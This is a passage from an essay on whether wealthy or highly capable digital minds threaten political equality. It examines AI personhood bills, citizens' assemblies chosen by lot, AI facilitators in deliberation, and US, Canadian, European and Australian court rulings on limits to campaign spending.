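Smith, Caviola and Alexander oppose the bills in a 2026 report, whose main points appear in *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*. They think legislators cannot settle by vote whether an AI system could be conscious, a question on which experts disagree. They also doubt that the bills would achieve their sponsors' practical aims. A child can become attached to a chatbot whether or not it is legally a person, and courts can already hold several parties liable for one harm. They are undecided on personhood itself and ask only that legislators avoid a lasting commitment.

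In AI Frontiers, Alexander and Caviola add that an AI agent with property could have something to lose by breaking the law, as a company does. They concede that property could also help such agents gain political power, and that a company might create huge numbers of digital voters. They propose banning the specific dangers, such as voting by AI systems or access to bank accounts. A ban on election spending would fit this approach, and a legislature could repeal it without reversing a declaration about what AI systems are.

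The risk of locking in a mistake is real but easy to overstate, since a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. But a group that cannot vote, own anything or sue would depend entirely on others to ask for repeal. The Regulatory Review suggests sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. These would at least make legislators decide again when the evidence had changed.

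Personhood bans have a further weakness as protection for elections, because they leave the wealth that AI systems produce with human owners, who may spend it on politics. AI Frontiers also points out that the laws already in force do not settle whether an AI system may run a corporation. An American company that took all its decisions from a digital mind would still be American. On Kavanaugh's account it would belong to the political community, so the reasoning in Bluman for barring foreign political spending would not apply to it. Some of the newer bills would bar AI systems from corporate office, but a human director could still do whatever the digital mind advised.

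## The case for decisions by citizens chosen by lot

Even if digital minds' money were banned from elections, candidates would still need someone's money and a talent for winning votes. Some philosophers think elections will always reward both, so societies should give at least some decisions to people chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. Athens filled its Council of 500 by lot from 462 to 322 BC, and Florence chose its government that way from 1328 to 1530, as Procaccia (2025) recounts in *Sortition*. Sortition's present defenders have human citizens in mind, so applying their arguments to digital minds is an inference.

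### No campaigns to fund and no re-election to buy

Guerrero (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, traces much of the power of wealthy groups to voters' ignorance. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study policy, and much of it is too technical for them to follow. They can't tell whether a representative is serving them well, so the threat of voting that person out has little effect. Wealthy groups can then capture officials, which for Guerrero means getting them to put the interests of the powerful first. On this view, a spending cap would not solve the problem, because voters would still know too little to hold officials accountable.

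Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with a system he calls lottocracy. In the 2021 version, thirty national bodies each make law on one subject, such as farming or health. Each has 300 members, drawn by lot from all adult citizens, who serve for three years. They hear from experts and campaigners, consult the public, and then draft and vote on laws. Nobody has to serve, but the pay might be around $500,000 a year. To receive it, members would have to avoid forbidden contact with interested parties and take no money from them before or after their term.

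Choosing citizens by lot removes much of the influence that money buys in an election. Nobody stands for office, so a rich group can't groom a candidate, pay for a campaign or threaten to fund a rival. In Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, Guerrero says ending campaign promises, political advertisements and re-election could free legislatures from corporate control.

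The political scientist Hélène Landemore proposes a related system, open democracy. Its central body is also chosen by lot but deals with every subject. Citizens outside it can propose laws, contribute through an online platform and vote in referendums on central issues. Next Big Idea Club's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* gives her principle as "one person, one lottery ticket". In a symposium introduced by Mansbridge, Landemore says she could accept an elected executive and expects most Western countries to end up with a mix of lotteries and elections.

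In *Ensuring Fair Value*, Scott argues that lottocracy secures fair value better than elections can. A lottery goes further than Rawls asked, because it gives gifted and ungifted citizens the same chance of office. A digital mind's wealth and ability would therefore not improve its chance of office.

But fair value also covers influence over decisions, and an equal chance of holding office may be very small. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, reports that Guerrero's 2024 book puts a citizen's lifetime odds of serving at roughly 12%. The national bodies in the book would take in 3,000 new members a year, so each of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States would have about a 0.07% chance of helping to make national law over sixty years. Nearly all of the 12% would have to come from state and local bodies.

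### From invitation to recommendation

Most modern citizens' assemblies are temporary and advisory. Organisers typically post invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses, and those willing to serve reply with details such as their age, sex, education and district. The organisers then use stratified selection to draw a panel that matches the population on these characteristics. Members usually receive some pay, travel costs and childcare. They hear evidence, question experts, talk in small groups with a facilitator who tries to include quieter members, and vote on recommendations. A review in Democracy Journal describes the experts as "on tap" rather than "on top", because members listen to them without deferring to them.

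Selecting a representative panel is hard because few people accept the invitation, and those who do are not typical of the population. Suppose half of a town's adults are graduates, but 80 of its 100 volunteers are. A plain lottery for a panel of ten would give each volunteer a 10% chance of a seat and select eight graduates on average. If the organisers reserve five seats for graduates and five for non-graduates, the panel matches the town's share of graduates, but each graduate's chance falls to 6.25% while each non-graduate's rises to 25%.

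Real assemblies apply several quotas at once. Older methods filled the seats one at a time and could leave a volunteer with an awkward combination of characteristics almost no chance of serving. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan et al., 2021) presents an algorithm that selects whole panels instead. It looks for panels that satisfy every quota and gives each a probability of being drawn. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of serving among the volunteers as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. The algorithm can't remove the inequality that the quotas require, such as the gap between 6.25% and 25%, but it avoids adding more.

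Quotas correct only for characteristics that organisers ask about. In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, Landa and Pevnick (2020) suspect that people who agree to serve would be more confident, more eager for fame and less worried by risk than people of the same age and class who refuse. People's circumstances also affect whether they serve. In Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny points out that someone living off a trust fund can take three years away more easily than someone caring for a sick grandparent.

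### The Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016 to 2018

The best-known modern example began in 2016, when the Irish parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens chaired by a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. They met at weekends until April 2018 and considered five subjects, including climate change and the ageing population. The first was the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave a foetus the same right to life as its mother and so ruled out nearly all abortions.

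The members spent five weekends on abortion. They heard from lawyers, doctors, ethicists, campaigners on both sides and women affected by the law, and talked at round tables with facilitators. The public sent in more than 12,000 submissions. In April 2017 the members voted by secret ballot:

- 87% opposed keeping the amendment in full.
- 57% wanted to replace it with a clause letting parliament make law on abortion.
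- 64% thought the law should allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, though most of them wanted a time limit.

A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the amendment. Later that year, Parliament legalised abortion on request up to twelve weeks of pregnancy.

Scholars disagree about whether the assembly caused any of this. The political scientist Christopher Achen thinks politicians mainly used it to deflect blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore replies that even if politicians already wanted reform, they had not dared to attempt it without the assembly, so it made a difference. The referendum result doesn't settle the disagreement, because a public that had already changed its mind would have produced similar majorities in the assembly and the referendum.

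According to a note in the symposium, the government dropped the assembly's detailed recommendations because they reflected the opinions of the liberal educated classes. This is only partly fair, since the members had voted to let parliament decide the details. But the law was narrower than they wanted. For example, 80% of them had supported abortion for serious but non-fatal foetal abnormalities, and the law includes no such ground.

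### Assemblies with more power

Some randomly chosen bodies do more than advise. Under Michigan's constitution, a commission of 13 voters (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) draws the electoral maps. Landemore, in an interview with Chwalisz in *Politics Without Politicians*, cites it as proof that such a body can make binding decisions. But its power had limits. In 2023 a federal court ruled that it had relied too heavily on race in drawing 13 districts around Detroit.

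The French climate convention of 2019 to 2020 came close to having the power to initiate laws, because President Macron promised to send its proposals to regulators, parliament or a referendum. Estimates of how many were adopted depend on the standard used, since a proposal that parliament weakened may count only under a looser standard. Landemore writes that at least a quarter of the recommendations became law, while Chwalisz says the vast majority entered legislation in some form. *Of civic love and the beauty of the lot* (Pope, 2026) counts 149 recommendations and calls their implementation by 2023 significant.

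The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has broader evidence. Public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations from 81% of the 55 assemblies for which it had data. But it had documented more than 600 assemblies in all, and governments may keep better records of the ones they listened to. Authorities can also accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

A 2026 Connecticut assembly on property taxes was designed to give members more control over their own proceedings. Landemore, one of 17 people on its governing committee, said the committee would give up its votes on 11 July and let the members choose their experts and timetable. This control over the process is separate from power over the state's tax law.

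### Deference and accountability

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that an assembly with power to make law asks everyone else to defer to it blindly. As Landa and Pevnick summarise her argument, citizens outside the assembly can't tell whether its policies rest on reasons they could reasonably accept. Good deliberation may make this worse, because members who change their minds after five weekends of evidence no longer think like the public they were chosen to resemble, and the public has not heard what persuaded them.

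Voters also defer to elected politicians on most questions, and few could explain last year's budget. But they can choose between parties whose policies differ in fairly predictable ways. Kolodny calculates that under Guerrero's system, about 99.997% of citizens would have no direct influence over national policy at any given time.

Landemore would let everyone vote on the most important proposals, as in Ireland. This answers much of Lafont's objection, but it also brings back campaigns, which a rich digital mind could pay for. The French climate convention could have asked for a referendum but chose not to, because members feared losing. Polls suggested that most of the public supported 13 of its 14 main proposals.

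Lafont would keep assemblies but give them no authority. *Minipublics beyond representation* (2019) distinguishes two uses for such assemblies. When an assembly disagrees with public opinion, its conclusions can prompt people to reconsider. When it agrees, citizens can use its conclusions to pressure a reluctant government. Nobody has to defer to the assembly, but elected politicians still make the final decisions, so the people who fund their campaigns keep their influence.

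Landa and Pevnick worry mainly about accountability. Elected politicians who want another term can't ignore the majority completely, whereas people drawn by lot will leave office whatever they do. If an industry becomes known for giving well-paid jobs to former members who helped it, current members have a strong reason to help, even without an explicit bargain.

The high salaries Guerrero proposes would make such favours expensive. A member of one of his 300-person bodies would earn $1.5 million over three years and could lose it for taking a reward. A digital mind with $20 million could offer the 151 members needed for a majority only about $132,000 each. One with $500 million could offer them $3.3 million each, so the system would then depend on catching members who accept. Kolodny adds that any rule strict enough to stop such rewards could probably be applied to elected politicians too.

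Harsher punishments might deter corruption, but Landa and Pevnick expect them to deter ordinary people from serving too. Scott suggests letting voters recall members, but that would give wealthy groups an election to spend money on. Shorter terms would make members rely on civil servants and lobbyists who know the subject better, while longer terms would give members more time to form useful friendships with lobbyists.

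### Capture by organisers and experts

People who run an assembly can influence it without bribing anyone, because they choose its question, timetable and witnesses. Landemore recalls a former member of France's 2022–23 convention on end-of-life care who complained that members had little control over any of these. When offered the chance to write their own report, members left it to the facilitators because they did not trust one another. Recruitment can also go wrong. In Ireland, a recruiter used personal contacts instead of random selection to find seven replacement members, who joined after the abortion votes.

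Giving members control over procedure, as in Connecticut, reduces the organisers' power, but it does less to limit the influence of outsiders who propose what the assembly should discuss. Kolodny imagines an industry that fears regulation and so floods a body on water quality with proposals on other matters. Few ordinary citizens would have time to compete, or would even know the body existed.

Experts pose a similar problem. Guerrero would make them show their credentials and disclose who funds them, and his book suggests drawing them at random from a database that professional associations help maintain. Random selection stops lobbyists from choosing the experts, but whoever decides who enters the database still has a good deal of influence.

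### Who speaks and who changes minds

Giving people equal seats doesn't guarantee that they will speak equally, and the rules of a discussion can matter as much as who takes part. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had small groups discuss how to distribute income, varying the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Women in the minority spoke much less than their equal share under majority rule, but the gap disappeared when a group with few women had to agree unanimously.

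People who speak more do not necessarily have more influence. Landemore cites a 2017 study in which Alice Siu found that wealthier and better-educated participants in Deliberative Polls had no greater influence than others. These events survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. A comparison of Irish debates on abortion found that the citizens' assembly deliberated better than a parliamentary committee.

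These results are encouraging for humans, but Landa and Pevnick argue that discussion goes well in such events partly because so little depends on the outcome, and that lobbyists would take more interest in a body that made law. The results are harder to extend to digital minds. Landemore also cites several studies in which participants who changed their views did so mainly because of the reasons they heard. If so, a digital mind much better than any human at finding reasons might have far more influence than the most educated person in Siu's data.

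### Digital minds as members, witnesses and facilitators

Suppose the town in the earlier examples gives its planning decisions to an assembly chosen by lot. The digital mind with $20 million can no longer fund a candidate, buy a councillor's loyalty with help at the next election, or win a seat by campaigning. It can still advertise to residents before the draw, submit proposals, pay for research that witnesses will quote, and offer members jobs afterwards. Its superior ability may matter more than in an election, because members have several weekends to listen to an argument, and voters seldom have that much time.

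If digital minds are members of the polity, some will serve in the assembly. They might accept invitations far more often than humans, since a digital mind that can think quickly or run in several places at once gives up little by attending. Suppose organisers invite 9,000 humans and 1,000 digital minds to join an assembly of 100, and 3% of the humans and 90% of the digital minds accept.

| Group | Invited | Volunteers | Average seats without a quota | Seats with a quota | Volunteer's chance with a quota |
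|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 9,000 | 270 | 23 | 90 | 33% |
| Digital minds | 1,000 | 900 | 77 | 10 | 1.1% |

Without a quota, digital minds would be a tenth of those invited but fill three-quarters of the seats. A quota that prevents this would make a digital volunteer about one-thirtieth as likely to serve as a human one. Setting it requires a rule for counting copies. Even ten digital members could dominate if they read every submission and arrived each morning with a finished draft. Equal speaking time would not stop them, because much of their advantage would come from work done between sessions. The assembly could have neutral staff prepare all drafts, or give every member the same help from an AI system.

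A digital mind could also appear as a witness without being a member. Human members already rely on experts they can't fully check, and they protect themselves by hearing experts who disagree. This protection would weaken if only digital minds understood the subject and most of them had learned it from the same source. The assembly could ask witnesses with different designers to criticise one another's evidence in writing, and give human specialists time to examine the replies. That would slow the digital witnesses down, but it would give members a better basis for judgment than how convincing each witness sounded.

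AI systems are now closest to filling the role of facilitator, as tools rather than members. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that reads each participant's opinion on a question and drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. Participants criticise the draft and the system revises it. More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

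A statement can be popular and still leave out what a minority cared about most. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, notes that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate. He sees uses for language models in moderating, translating and summarising, but treats political bias as the central question. Landemore would experiment with giving AI parts of the work, such as generating arguments. But she thinks that citizens who handed over all of it would lose the ability to understand their own decisions and end up deferring blindly to the AI.

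Bias in an AI facilitator could do more damage than the same bias in a human. If fourteen people each run one table, their biases may partly cancel out, and members can spot differences by comparing tables. If one system runs all fourteen, a slight tendency to summarise one side more generously will affect every table in the same direction, so comparing tables won't reveal it. An assembly could use several independently built systems, keep records of the original discussions so members can check the summaries, and let members dismiss a facilitator.

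## Whether courts accept equality as a reason to limit political spending

In many countries, judges have the final say on how far the law may limit spending on elections. Lawyers defend such limits on two main grounds. The *equality rationale* allows them in order to make citizens' political influence more equal. The *anti-corruption rationale* allows them only to prevent the exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of it. Rawls's guarantee of fair value needs the equality rationale, because rich members of a society can dominate its politics without bribing anyone. US courts reject the equality rationale, while courts in Canada, Australia and Europe have accepted versions of it. Their cases concern humans and human organisations, so applying them to digital minds is an inference.

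### *Buckley* and the difference between giving and spending

In 1974 Congress limited nearly every use of private money in federal campaigns. A person could give a candidate no more than $1,000 per election, and could spend no more than $1,000 a year on independent efforts to elect or defeat that candidate. The law also capped each campaign's total spending and how much of their own money candidates could spend. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits and struck down the spending limits.

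The justices thought that contribution limits restrict speech only slightly. A donor who gives $1,000 shows support for a candidate without explaining it, and a $10,000 gift would express little more. The candidate turns the money into words. A spending limit, by contrast, stops speakers from delivering their own message. A full-page advertisement in one city newspaper cost $6,971, nearly seven times what the law let a citizen spend in a year. The justices compared being free to speak without limit under a spending ceiling to being free to drive anywhere on a single tank of petrol.

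They also thought that contributions carry a greater risk of corruption than independent spending. A large gift may buy a favour, and bribery laws catch only the most blatant deals. But an advertisement that someone places without consulting the candidate may help the campaign little or even harm it, so it is less likely to buy a favour.

The government's lawyers had also defended the limits as a way to equalise citizens' influence. The justices replied, in the passage that Rawls attacked, that the First Amendment does not let a government restrict some people's speech to strengthen other people's. They added that earlier decisions guaranteeing citizens an equal vote regardless of wealth did not justify limiting what citizens may say before they vote.

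The Supreme Court allowed one kind of spending cap in *Buckley v. Valeo*. According to the FEC's summary of the case, presidential candidates who accept public funding can be held to a spending limit because accepting the money is voluntary.

### From *Austin* to *McCutcheon*

The Court moved some way towards the equality rationale in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). The Chamber, a business group, wanted to use its general funds for a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate, which Michigan law forbade corporations to do. Six of the nine justices upheld the law. Legal advantages such as limited liability and perpetual life help corporations amass huge fortunes, which have little to do with how many people share their political views. The majority feared that this money would distort elections. They denied that they were trying to equalise speakers, but it is hard to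 separate that aim from preventing this kind of distortion, since an heir's fortune is no better a measure of public support.

In 2010 the Court overruled *Austin* by five votes to four. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law made it a crime for corporations to pay for such broadcasts shortly before an election. In the majority opinion (*Citizens United v. FEC*, Justia), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that all speakers fund their speech with money from the marketplace, often from people who disagree with them. He argued that if great wealth and little public support were enough to justify a ban, Congress could silence newspaper companies too.

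Kennedy also argued that the law was a poor way to limit the influence of wealth. More than three-quarters of the corporations that pay federal income tax took in less than $1 million a year, yet the law covered them all. Rich individuals could still spend freely, and 24 of them had given $142 million to political groups in the 2004 election cycle. This is a good objection to a spending ban that applies only to corporations, but a legislature could meet it by exempting small corporations and limiting rich individuals. Kennedy's broader principles rule out that solution, because he held that speech does not lose its protection because of the speaker's identity or wealth, and that voters must be free to judge for themselves which speakers deserve attention.

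He also held that independent spending does not corrupt officials, even if it gains the spender influence or access. A federal appeals court soon concluded in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010) that groups that only spend independently may accept donations of any size. These groups became known as super PACs.

The Court has also struck down laws that tried to narrow the gap without capping anyone's spending. In *Davis v. FEC* (2008), five justices rejected a law that tripled the contribution limit for some House candidates when a rich rival spent heavily from a personal fortune. They objected that levelling electoral opportunities requires Congress to judge "which strengths should be permitted to contribute to the outcome of an election". In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), a majority of five struck down a scheme that gave publicly funded candidates more money when privately funded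 rivals, or groups supporting them, spent more. The majority thought this penalised the rivals for speaking. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, replied that the scheme silenced nobody and paid for additional speech. A state may still give publicly funded candidates a fixed sum, but it may not increase that sum because an opponent is spending heavily.

*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) removed a limit on the total that one person could give to all federal candidates and party committees, which was $123,200 for 2013–14. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may target only "quid pro quo" corruption, a direct exchange of official acts for money. An official who feels grateful to donors or gives them better access is not corrupt in this sense. The definition therefore excludes most of the unequal political influence that worried Rawls.

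### The 2026 decision on party spending

The Supreme Court went further on 30 June 2026, when six justices struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, for example on an advertisement that a candidate's staff helped to plan (*National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*). The limits for a national party committee had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and from $130,600 to $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The limit for a presidential candidate in 2024 was about $32.4 million.

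Republican committees and two politicians, including JD Vance, had sued in 2022. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), an appeals court upheld the limits in 2024 because it had to follow *Colorado II*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision that had upheld them. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the federal government agreed with the challengers, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend the limits.

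Brett Kavanaugh, who had also written the *Bluman* opinion on foreign money, held for the majority that Congress may not limit spending to level the playing field, to reduce the amount of money in politics, or to curb donors' influence. The remaining concern was that donors could evade the limit on gifts to candidates by giving to a party, which would then pay the candidate's bills. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but thought other rules already addressed it. Limits on gifts to candidates remain, money earmarked for a candidate counts as a gift to that candidate, and parties must disclose what they receive and spend. Most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and no evidence had emerged that donors used this to corrupt candidates. The majority therefore overruled *Colorado II*.

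Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied by following a single cheque. A donor may give a candidate $7,000 for the primary and general elections together, a national party committee $44,300, and each state party committee $10,000. A candidate may raise money jointly with the national committee and 50 state committees, so the donor can write one cheque for:

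$7,000 + $44,300 + (50 × $10,000) = $551,300

The state committees often send their shares to the national committee, sometimes on the same day. Under the old limits, the national committee could spend little of this money on the candidate's bills. It can now pay for everything from advertisements to catering. The donor does not have to earmark the money, so the earmarking rule does not apply. Disclosure will reveal the cheque, but not whether the candidate promised a subsidy in return.

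Kagan's argument is hard to dismiss because it accepts the majority's narrow definition of corruption. The lack of scandals in the states is some evidence against her argument, but it is weaker evidence than Kavanaugh suggests because corrupt bargains are secret.

Kavanaugh also noted that political action committees had raised more than $15.7 billion in 2023–24, while the parties had raised $2.7 billion, and said that *Colorado II* had helped give outside groups an "unfair advantage". He was therefore willing to treat unequal influence as a reason to remove a limit on speech, but not to impose one. Kagan noted that the Court's earlier decisions had done much to create the imbalance.

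Several federal limits on private donors survive.

| Use of a donor's money | Limit after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gift to one candidate, for the primary and general elections | $7,000 |
| Gift to a national party committee | $44,300 |
| Gift to one state party committee | $10,000 |
| One cheque to Kagan's joint committee | $551,300 |
| Advertisement planned with the candidate | Counts towards the $7,000 |
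| Independent expenditure | None |

Kavanaugh wrote that the decision did not address coordination between candidates and outside groups. Like *Colorado II*, which it replaced, the decision concerns only federal law. *Supreme Court Strikes Down Political Party Coordinated Expenditure Limits*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, which filed a brief supporting the challengers, notes that whether similar state limits survive will depend on each state's law.

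If the law allowed the digital mind with $20 million to donate on the same terms as a human, the mind could give a candidate $7,000 and spend the other $19,993,000 on its own advertisements for the same candidate.

### Courts that accept equality

Canada's Supreme Court took a very different view in *Harper v. Canada* (2004), when six of its nine judges upheld federal limits on election advertising by anyone other than a party or candidate. The limits were $150,000 nationally and $3,000 in any one district. Stephen Harper, who later became prime minister, had challenged them while leading a conservative campaign group.

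Writing for the majority, Justice Michel Bastarache reasoned that if a few rich people or groups dominate an election campaign, others lose a reasonable chance to be heard, and voters may hear too little from the other side to choose well. He concluded that limiting some people's spending can therefore serve the purposes of free expression. Bastarache did not require proof that rich groups had already dominated Canadian elections, because he thought such harm was difficult to measure and a reasoned fear of it was enough. The dissenters objected that $150,000 would not even pay for a full-page advertisement in the country's major newspapers. Newspaper prices had also impressed the justices in *Buckley*. Such prices are good evidence that a particular limit is too low, but not that every limit is wrong.

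In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by nine votes to eight that Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio was compatible with freedom of expression. The ban applies all year and covers campaign groups as well as parties. Animal Defenders International had wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority accepted that Parliament could stop wealthy groups from buying an advantage in the most influential media, and gave weight to how carefully Parliament had considered the question. They thought a narrower ban would tempt rich interests to create front groups and would force officials to make contentious decisions about whom to exempt. The group could still use newspapers, leaflets and the internet. The dissenters thought the ban far too broad, and hard to reconcile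 with the Court's 2001 ruling against a similar Swiss ban.

The Australian state of New South Wales capped political donations at $5,000 a year to a party and $2,000 to a candidate, and barred property developers from donating at all. Jeff McCloy, a developer and former mayor, challenged both rules in *McCloy v. New South Wales* (2015). All seven judges of Australia's High Court upheld the caps, and six upheld the ban. Four of the judges wrote jointly that equal opportunity to take part in politics is an aspect of the representative democracy that the Australian constitution guarantees, so a legislature may try to stop the wealthy from drowning out everyone else.

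*Harper* conflicts with American law more sharply than *McCloy* does. US courts would strike down a limit on independent advertising like the Canadian one upheld in *Harper*, whereas they allow caps on donations, as *McCloy* did, though for a different reason.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the constitutions. Canada's Charter of Rights allows reasonable limits on free expression if the government can justify them in a free and democratic society, and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar qualification. Australia's constitution has no express right to free speech, so its judges infer a freedom of political communication from the provisions on elections. The First Amendment's text mentions no permissible limits on speech. But US judges have read exceptions into it, including one for preventing corruption, so the text alone cannot explain why they reject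 an exception for equality.

### Whether to trust government to equalise voices

Many defenders of *Buckley* concede that political influence is unequal but do not trust politicians, who have a stake in the result, to correct it. Kennedy based much of his opinion in *Citizens United* on this kind of mistrust, warning that laws restricting certain speakers are often a way to control what people hear.

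The record in *Buckley* gives only mixed support to the suspicion that spending limits serve the incumbents who write them. In 1972, 20 major-party House candidates spent more than the later limits would have allowed, and 14 of them were not incumbents. In 1974, 22 candidates did so, but only three of them were challenging an incumbent, while nine were running for open seats.

Kathleen Sullivan (1997) raises a more basic difficulty in *Political Money and Freedom of Speech*: the state must treat citizens equally when they vote, but it normally leaves them free in public discussion, even though some will be heard much more than others. Reformers who want to equalise campaign spending treat campaigns as part of voting, whereas *Buckley* treats them as part of discussion. If the state may equalise campaign advertising, it is unclear why it may not also equalise newspapers or books about politics.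 The Canadian law drew a workable boundary by covering only advertising during the official campaign and exempting news and editorials, but a rich person can still buy a newspaper or start campaigning early.

Judges who accept equality as a reason to limit political spending can still strike down particular limits. In 2019, Australia's High Court struck down a New South Wales law that had roughly halved what outside groups could spend, because the state had not shown that so low a cap was necessary. In *Ontario v. Working Families Coalition* (2025), Canada's Supreme Court struck down a provincial limit on political advertising by outside groups in the year before an election. Politicians had claimed that the limit promoted equality, but the majority found that it gave political parties a disproportionate voice and so undermined citizens' right to take a meaningful part in elections.

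These cases weaken the argument that a court must either forbid equalising laws or leave politicians free to abuse them. But the Ontario decision was five to four, so the outcome of such cases can depend on which judges hear them. *Buckley*'s defenders could reasonably prefer a rule that gives judges less discretion, even if it leaves influence more unequal. The American rule has not prevented close votes, however, since the US Supreme Court also decided *Citizens United*, *Davis*, *Arizona Free Enterprise* and *McCutcheon* five to four.

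### Whether the anti-corruption rationale depends on equality

For years, supporters of regulation in the United States avoided the ban on equalising by defining "corruption" more broadly. In *Colorado II*, the Court counted a donor's undue influence over an official as corruption. But if a senator returns donors' calls first, without trading votes for money, the complaint seems to be about unequal influence, because other citizens have to wait. Since *McCutcheon*, the Court has largely removed this broader definition from the law.

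Richard Hasen, whose voucher plan Pevnick criticised, would prefer reformers to defend equality openly. He has argued that broader definitions of corruption, such as Lawrence Lessig's idea that Congress depends improperly on its funders, are really arguments about equality. Hasen's approach is more candid, but it would require American judges to overturn a principle they have repeated for 50 years.

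In *Corruption, Equality, and Campaign Finance Reform* (1994), David Strauss suggests that even exchanges of money for political favours are objectionable largely because citizens have unequal amounts to give. If everyone had the same $100 to donate, and a councillor adopted whichever housing policy attracted more donations, the councillor would be responding to what citizens want and how strongly they want it, much as politicians respond to votes.

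But the argument does not cover every corrupt exchange. If the same councillor sells building permits for $100 each, everyone can afford one, but the councillor still betrays a duty to decide applications on their merits. The anti-corruption rationale therefore has a core that does not depend on equality. That core would still matter if humans and digital minds had equal wealth, but it would give no reason to limit a digital mind that dominated elections honestly.

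Post (2013), in *Representative Democracy*, looks for a justification for limiting political spending that depends on neither bribery nor equality. He thinks Americans have understood self-government both as taking part in public discussion, the view of the majority in *Citizens United*, and as choosing representatives, which the dissenters emphasised. Post connects the two by arguing that free speech serves self-government only if the public trusts elections to produce officials who respond to public opinion. A law that maintains this trust would then advance the purpose of the First Amendment. He rejects appeals to "equality" and "distortion" because they conflict with basic principles of free-speech law.

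Kennedy had already asserted in *Citizens United* that the appearance of influence or access would not make voters lose faith in democracy. Surveys could disprove that claim about what people believe, so Post's argument at least raises a question that both sides can investigate. The argument may be risky where some members of society are digital minds. If many humans distrusted any official whom a digital mind had supported, a legislature could cite their distrust as a reason to silence digital minds that had done nothing wrong. Judges would have to ask whether the distrust was justified, and to answer that they might well have to return to the question of how much influence any member should have.

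### Digital minds as speakers

Kennedy's reasoning in *Citizens United* could protect a digital mind's political spending, because he held that political speech keeps its protection whatever its source. He wrote that certain types of speakers are not entitled to less protection just because the Constitution's framers may not have known of them. He was thinking of media companies, but a lawyer for a digital mind could make the same argument.

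But Kennedy also called corporations "associations of citizens", which suggests that their speech is protected because there are humans behind it. A digital mind acting for itself might have no human behind it. In 1983 a federal appeals court dismissed a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a "talking" cat in Augusta, Georgia, because a cat is not a person. Digital minds would be in much the same legal position in a state that denied them personhood.

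The interests of listeners might justify protecting a digital mind's speech. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argue in *Siri-ously?* (2016) that free-speech law gives so much weight to the value of speech for listeners, and to the danger of government control, that it could protect the output of a computer with no human speaker. But listeners' interests do not always prevail, as *Bluman* shows.

American judges have so far been cautious about AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case concerned a product that had harmed a child, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a political pamphlet. But it shows that a judge may take listeners' rights seriously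 without accepting that an AI system is a speaker.

If the law treats a digital mind as property, its owner has a much stronger claim. An owner who approves a digital mind's advertisements and spends $5 million on them is in the same legal position as a candidate's supporter who hires an agency. The claim is less certain if the owner never sees the advertisements. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company's removal of posts would still express human choices if an AI system decided which to remove. The same doubt could apply to an owner who gave a digital mind $5 million and told it to support whomever it liked, though the owner could probably remove most of that doubt by reading and approving each message.

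*Buckley* is also relevant to whether a spending cap could include computing. The justices held that a limit on money restricts speech because nearly every way of reaching a large audience costs money. If a digital mind had free-speech rights, it could make this argument more convincingly than any human, because it must pay for the computing it needs to think.

Contribution limits would be easier to defend, because the danger of bribery does not depend on what kind of mind is paying. But copying would defeat them, as it would a spending cap. If each copy counted as a donor, 10,000 copies of a digital mind could together give one candidate $70 million. American law has faced a similar problem with corporations and unions, which can set up many political funds. The justices noted in *Buckley* that the law at the time gave each local fund its own limit if the fund chose its candidates independently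 of the parent organisation. That test would work badly for copies, which might decide without consulting one another and still all choose the same candidate, because they share the same values and reason in the same way.

American courts would be even less likely to accept a law aimed at superior ability. The majority in *Davis* objected to Congress deciding which of a candidate's strengths may affect an election, and ability is a more respectable strength than wealth. A law that gave human candidates extra money whenever a digital mind campaigned against them would also conflict with *Arizona Free Enterprise*.

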